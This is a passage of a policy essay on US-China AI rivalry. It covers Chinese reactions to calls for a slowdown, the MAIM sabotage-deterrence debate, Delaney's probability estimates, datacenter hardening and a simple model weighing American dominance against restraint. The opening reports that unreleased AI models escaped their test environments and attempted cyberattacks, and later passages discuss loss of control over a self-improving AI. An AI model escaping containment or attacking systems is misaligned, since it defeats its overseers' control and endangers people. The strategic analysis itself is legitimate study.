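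China rejected calls to slow AI development. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace in September, after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The same week, its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six dangers of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Trump was no keener on binding limits, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, had already judged that neither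 country was ready to slow down, though they thought the two had plenty to discuss.

A stronger Chinese warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which published an article warning that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI pursuing aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and that this could endanger humanity's existence. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest warning about existential risk that such an authoritative Chinese outlet has carried. However, the article does not necessarily state the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down. The warning matters to the argument about breakout because a government that expects to lose control of an intelligence recursion has less to gain from starting one secretly. One article cannot establish that China's leaders expect this, or that they would act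 on that view under pressure.

Some people in China are more cautious than the government. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first in the China Daily interview *Superintelligence development* (2026). The newspaper presented this as his own view.

Chinese developers are working towards AI that improves itself. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to close the gap with American companies. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology firms set out five stages towards AI that improves without human intervention (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). The company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". These plans are better evidence of what China might do than a summit statement, but they show ambition,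 not cheating. The five-stage plan was published openly, American companies are pursuing the same kind of research, and none of the year's announced agreements forbade it. China has not yet had an agreed limit on frontier AI that it could keep or break.

### How would a Chinese planner judge American promises?

An official in Beijing could just as easily make the breakout argument with the United States as the likely cheat. American companies are ahead, a congressional commission has urged a race to AGI, and even MAIM's proponents have presented it as a way to keep a strategic advantage.

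The official would also notice that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas datacenters that Chinese firms rent. The day after the meeting, Bessent insisted that American companies had to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne. He said the military pledge had nothing to do with that competition. A Chinese planner might find the distinction hard to accept, since which country could safely abandon the pledge would depend on who held the lead.

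Some in China already read American safety proposals this way. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke wants the talks kept separate from economic competition, so that neither side can use existential risks as bargaining chips.

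In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) propose using economic and technological pressure instead. They argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle Chinese AI to win a mutual deal. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, they rely more on leverage than goodwill, although their leverage would last only as long as China needed something that Washington could withhold. Their point about second place also weakens the claim that China would break any restraint, because China would have an unusually strong reason to cheat on a freeze that locked in an American lead, and less reason to cheat on equal limits. Advocates of American dominance, however, would not want to offer equal limits.

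American policy may be too changeable for a planner to rely on. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes US technology controls as caught between making deals with China and strictly enforcing limits on chips, and predicts a middle path. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington would test the détente. A promise that depends on one president's relations with Xi might not outlast that presidency or those relations.

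Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules. But by then China would have no way to punish the United States for breaking its word. A Chinese planner who applied Aschenbrenner's reasoning about breakout would want to secure better terms, or stop the American project, while China still could.

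## Could the United States win a decisive lead without being stopped?

Hendrycks and colleagues' main reply to the hegemony objection is that China could stop an American bid for dominance and would not wait for the United States to complete one. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises their case against an American Manhattan Project, which is that nobody could hide it and that rivals would see it as a threat and respond with hostile countermeasures. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, it hardly matters whether an American monopoly would be safer than a balance of power, because an attempt to gain one would end in sabotage, a settlement or a war.

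Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks this prediction into steps. According to Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, three things have to be true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

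He gives the first claim a probability of about 70%, the second about 60% if the first is true, and the third about 60% if the first two are true. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working as its proponents predict.

That does not leave a 75% chance of an American victory. Delaney's figures imply four outcomes:

| Outcome | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
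| China expects to, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The second row is the most promising for someone who wants American dominance. The third row includes wars and cases where American developers continue at protected sites. The first row is harder to interpret because China might be calm for good reasons or bad ones.

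### Would China see it coming?

Delaney doubts that China would expect to lose its power, mainly because nuclear deterrents are hard to defeat. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Even a swarm of tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. China would have less reason to attack American datacenters if it believed its deterrent would survive, but if that belief were correct, the United States would not get a strategic monopoly either.

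Advocates of dominance need a different scenario, in which the US lead is decisive but China fails to recognise it. This could happen. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies can report what an American company is building, but they cannot easily predict what an unprecedented technology will do.

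Two readers who commented on Delaney's essay disagreed with his 70% estimate, one thinking it too low and the other too high. The first raised it to 90%, arguing that China would want to weaken American projects just to keep pace, whether or not it believed in total domination. The second thought senior Communist Party officials would find the idea outlandish, and that confident technology executives could always assure them that China was only slightly behind. Officials do make this kind of mistake, but an American strategy that relied on it would work only if the mistake lasted until the lead was secure, and each visible advance in American AI would make that less likely.

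### Would China act on a threat nobody had seen?

Mowshowitz doubts that a state would risk war over a danger that was still speculative. He points out that states have rarely launched strikes to prevent a rival from gaining a weapon, even when doing so would have made strategic sense. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would do enough to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is harder to define than a bomb, so leaders would also be tempted to tell themselves that nothing decisive was happening.

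North Korea is not a close precedent, however, because its bomb did not threaten to disarm the United States, whereas an American strategic monopoly would disarm China. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* treats stability during the transition as a real concern, and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Attacks also vary greatly in risk. Delaney's list runs from hacking and hired saboteurs who cut cables, through assassinations of researchers and missile strikes, to a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across the United States. He adds that China's long-range missiles apparently cannot deliver a conventional strike that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear, which is a strong reason for Beijing not to fire them. The more worried of his two readers thought China was about 95% likely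 to use the milder methods and perhaps 20% likely to use the extreme ones. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands would not need to be convinced about superintelligence before using the milder methods, because they prepare to spy on and disrupt rivals' technology even when little is at stake.

Much therefore depends on whether the milder methods would be enough. MIRI thinks they would probably only slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about AI rivalry, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, and both sides kept advancing, but more slowly.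 MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage, partly because supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

China could prevent a decisive lead by merely delaying an American project. A six-month delay would erase a six-month American lead, provided that China kept working and escaped sabotage itself, but it would only shorten a two-year lead to 18 months. Stealing a model could also narrow the gap, without damaging anything. The long lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety would therefore also protect against mild sabotage, though China would have years to try something stronger.

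### Why sabotage might not deter Washington

Even a threat that China could carry out might not change American policy, because halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

Deterrence is harder when the prize is large, as some invented numbers show. Suppose American leaders value a decisive lead 20 times as much as what they would give up to pursue it. If sabotage had a 90% chance of defeating the project, the attempt would still be worth, on average, twice what they gave up. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, and warns that rivals might have to threaten targets beyond AI, which would make escalation more likely.

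Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to slow and steer a rival that races regardless, and also to expose its intentions. A state that rejected talks and inspections while fortifying its projects would confirm that it was hostile, and others could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". The phrase is vague, but it must include more serious attacks. The United States could therefore lose much more than one project if it ignored a warning.

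Delaney expects that prospect to make the United States cautious. Voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and the United States could still achieve most of its aims under a settlement in which both countries remained great powers. China would probably have to limit its own AI too, since attacking American projects while racing ahead would invite retaliation. An American president could present the slowdown as a response to safety concerns, which would be easier than admitting that China had forced it.

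The president might also refuse to back down. Giving way could look weak, and American officials might dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Delaney's 60% probability of an American retreat is a judgement about how leaders would act in a crisis with no close precedent, so it deserves less weight than its use in a calculation suggests.

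### Retaliation, hardening and concealment

The United States could try to win a decisive lead by making sabotage too dangerous or too difficult. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, describes a strategy in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, harden its AI projects, and make it difficult for China to judge how advanced they were or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this "a risky strategy" and do not endorse it, but they say it keeps a decisive American victory possible and is not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

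The threat of retaliation has some basis in existing policy. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. But they would have to believe that an American president would start such a war over a datacenter, even though China could retaliate against American cities. The threat is more believable as a response to a missile strike than to untraceable sabotage of a few training runs.

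Two comments below the article defend MAIM. The first is almost certainly by Hendrycks, because it is written on behalf of the paper's authors and its wording closely matches a post of his that MIRI quotes. He argues, as he later did with Khoja, that rivals would have time to disrupt a recursion. The second commenter, whose identity is less clear, accepts that a state could undermine MAIM by threatening all-out retaliation, dispersing its chips and hiding its progress. This commenter calls the retaliatory threat "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. A rival could respond by treating the protection as a red line, for example by threatening to attack a large underground datacenter while it is still being built.

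That reply raises a serious problem of timing, because bunkers and dispersed computing networks take time to build and a project remains vulnerable until they are ready. Hardening could still work if it happened gradually enough that no single step seemed worth starting a war over, or if more efficient algorithms let developers train powerful models at small, hidden sites.

Delaney suggests that a racing United States should also reassure China that it does not plan to crush it, perhaps by building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But China could not check such a promise without seeing the systems, which a policy of concealment would prevent.

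The United States could have reason to harden its datacenters without trying to win the AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient in order to deter conflict and keep technological progress going. It draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Beijing might still find it hard to tell whether a fortified datacenter was meant to deter conflict or to help the United States win the race.

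### When could Washington offer a deal?

Aschenbrenner accepts that rivals would want to attack. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he predicts "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before their owner gains a sufficient physical advantage, such as impenetrable missile defence or drone swarms. He proposes offering China a deal once an American victory is clear, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

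As the US lead grew, China would have more reason to accept the deal but also more reason to attack. Before the lead was clear, China might refuse the deal because it could still hope to catch up. Once the lead was clear, China would have to choose between trusting the United States and attacking while the American datacenters were still vulnerable. Superintelligence would not protect the datacenters immediately, because even a brilliant design for missile defence has to be manufactured and deployed.

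An offer could come early enough if China already expected to lose but the United States could not yet disarm it. China would then have something to gain from a settlement and some power to enforce it. But the United States would have to give up something substantial, such as sole control of the most advanced systems, which would bring the deal close to the joint supervision that Hendrycks and colleagues favour. If Washington waited until China could no longer hurt it, it could keep the monopoly, but it would first have to survive the period when China had the most reason to attack.

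### Have American advances provoked threats?

Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China might outbuild the United States. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, and he thought it could probably make enough chips. Delaney gives more weight to China's disadvantage in computing power, which might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

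That disadvantage makes a large American lead more plausible. But Delaney also points out that computing power is very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy, so the datacenters behind an American lead would be obvious targets.

The United States is trying to widen its lead over China. If the Commerce Department's November chip restrictions work, Chinese companies will find it harder to stay close behind American ones. But Delaney lists confidence in catching up as one reason China might not resort to sabotage, so successful restrictions could also make sabotage more likely.

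American companies are also open about their plans to automate AI research. In late October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly announced that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so foreign governments can learn that target date without spying.

If MAIM's descriptive claim is right, such developments should provoke threats. MIRI asked in April 2025 why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage American AI projects in response. Beijing may have issued private warnings. If it has not, American officials have no explicit threat to restrain them, and Mowshowitz argues that MAIM requires each side to be confident that the other will act. The lack of public threats is moderate evidence that MAIM does not yet work as a deterrent. It would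 be much stronger evidence if it continued as OpenAI or another company approached full automation.

### A worked comparison

The choice between a bid for dominance and mutual restraint depends on several risks at once. The following model is the author's illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Score an American-led outcome as 1, a lasting balance of power as *v*, and either a catastrophe or a successful Chinese breakout as 0. Let *q* be the chance that an American bid causes a catastrophic war, *r* the chance that it ends in loss of control, and *b* the chance that China breaks out under restraint. Then:

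- A bid is worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).
- Restraint is worth (1 − *b*)*v*.

With *q* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.8, the bid scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Restraint scores 0.76 if the chance of a Chinese breakout is 5%, and 0.64 if it is 20%. The two options score the same at 10%, so a fairly small disagreement about that chance can change which one scores higher.

Other disagreements matter as much. Someone who values a balance of power at 0.7 would prefer the bid even if China were certain to comply. Someone who kept *v* at 0.8 but put the risk of war at 10% would also prefer it, because the bid would then score 0.81. But Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely in a full-speed recursion. If *r* is 0.5, with *v* at 0.8 and the risk of war at 20%, the bid scores 0.4, and restraint is better unless the chance of a Chinese breakout exceeds 50%.

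The model omits the outcome MAIM's proponents expect, in which sabotage stops a bid without a war. Even under restraint, a mistaken attack could start a war and a jointly supervised superintelligence could escape control, but the model leaves out both risks. It treats war and loss of control as independent, although fear of an attack could push American developers to take more risks with safety. It also gives every American-led outcome a full score of 1, including one in which an American leader uses the monopoly to stay in power.
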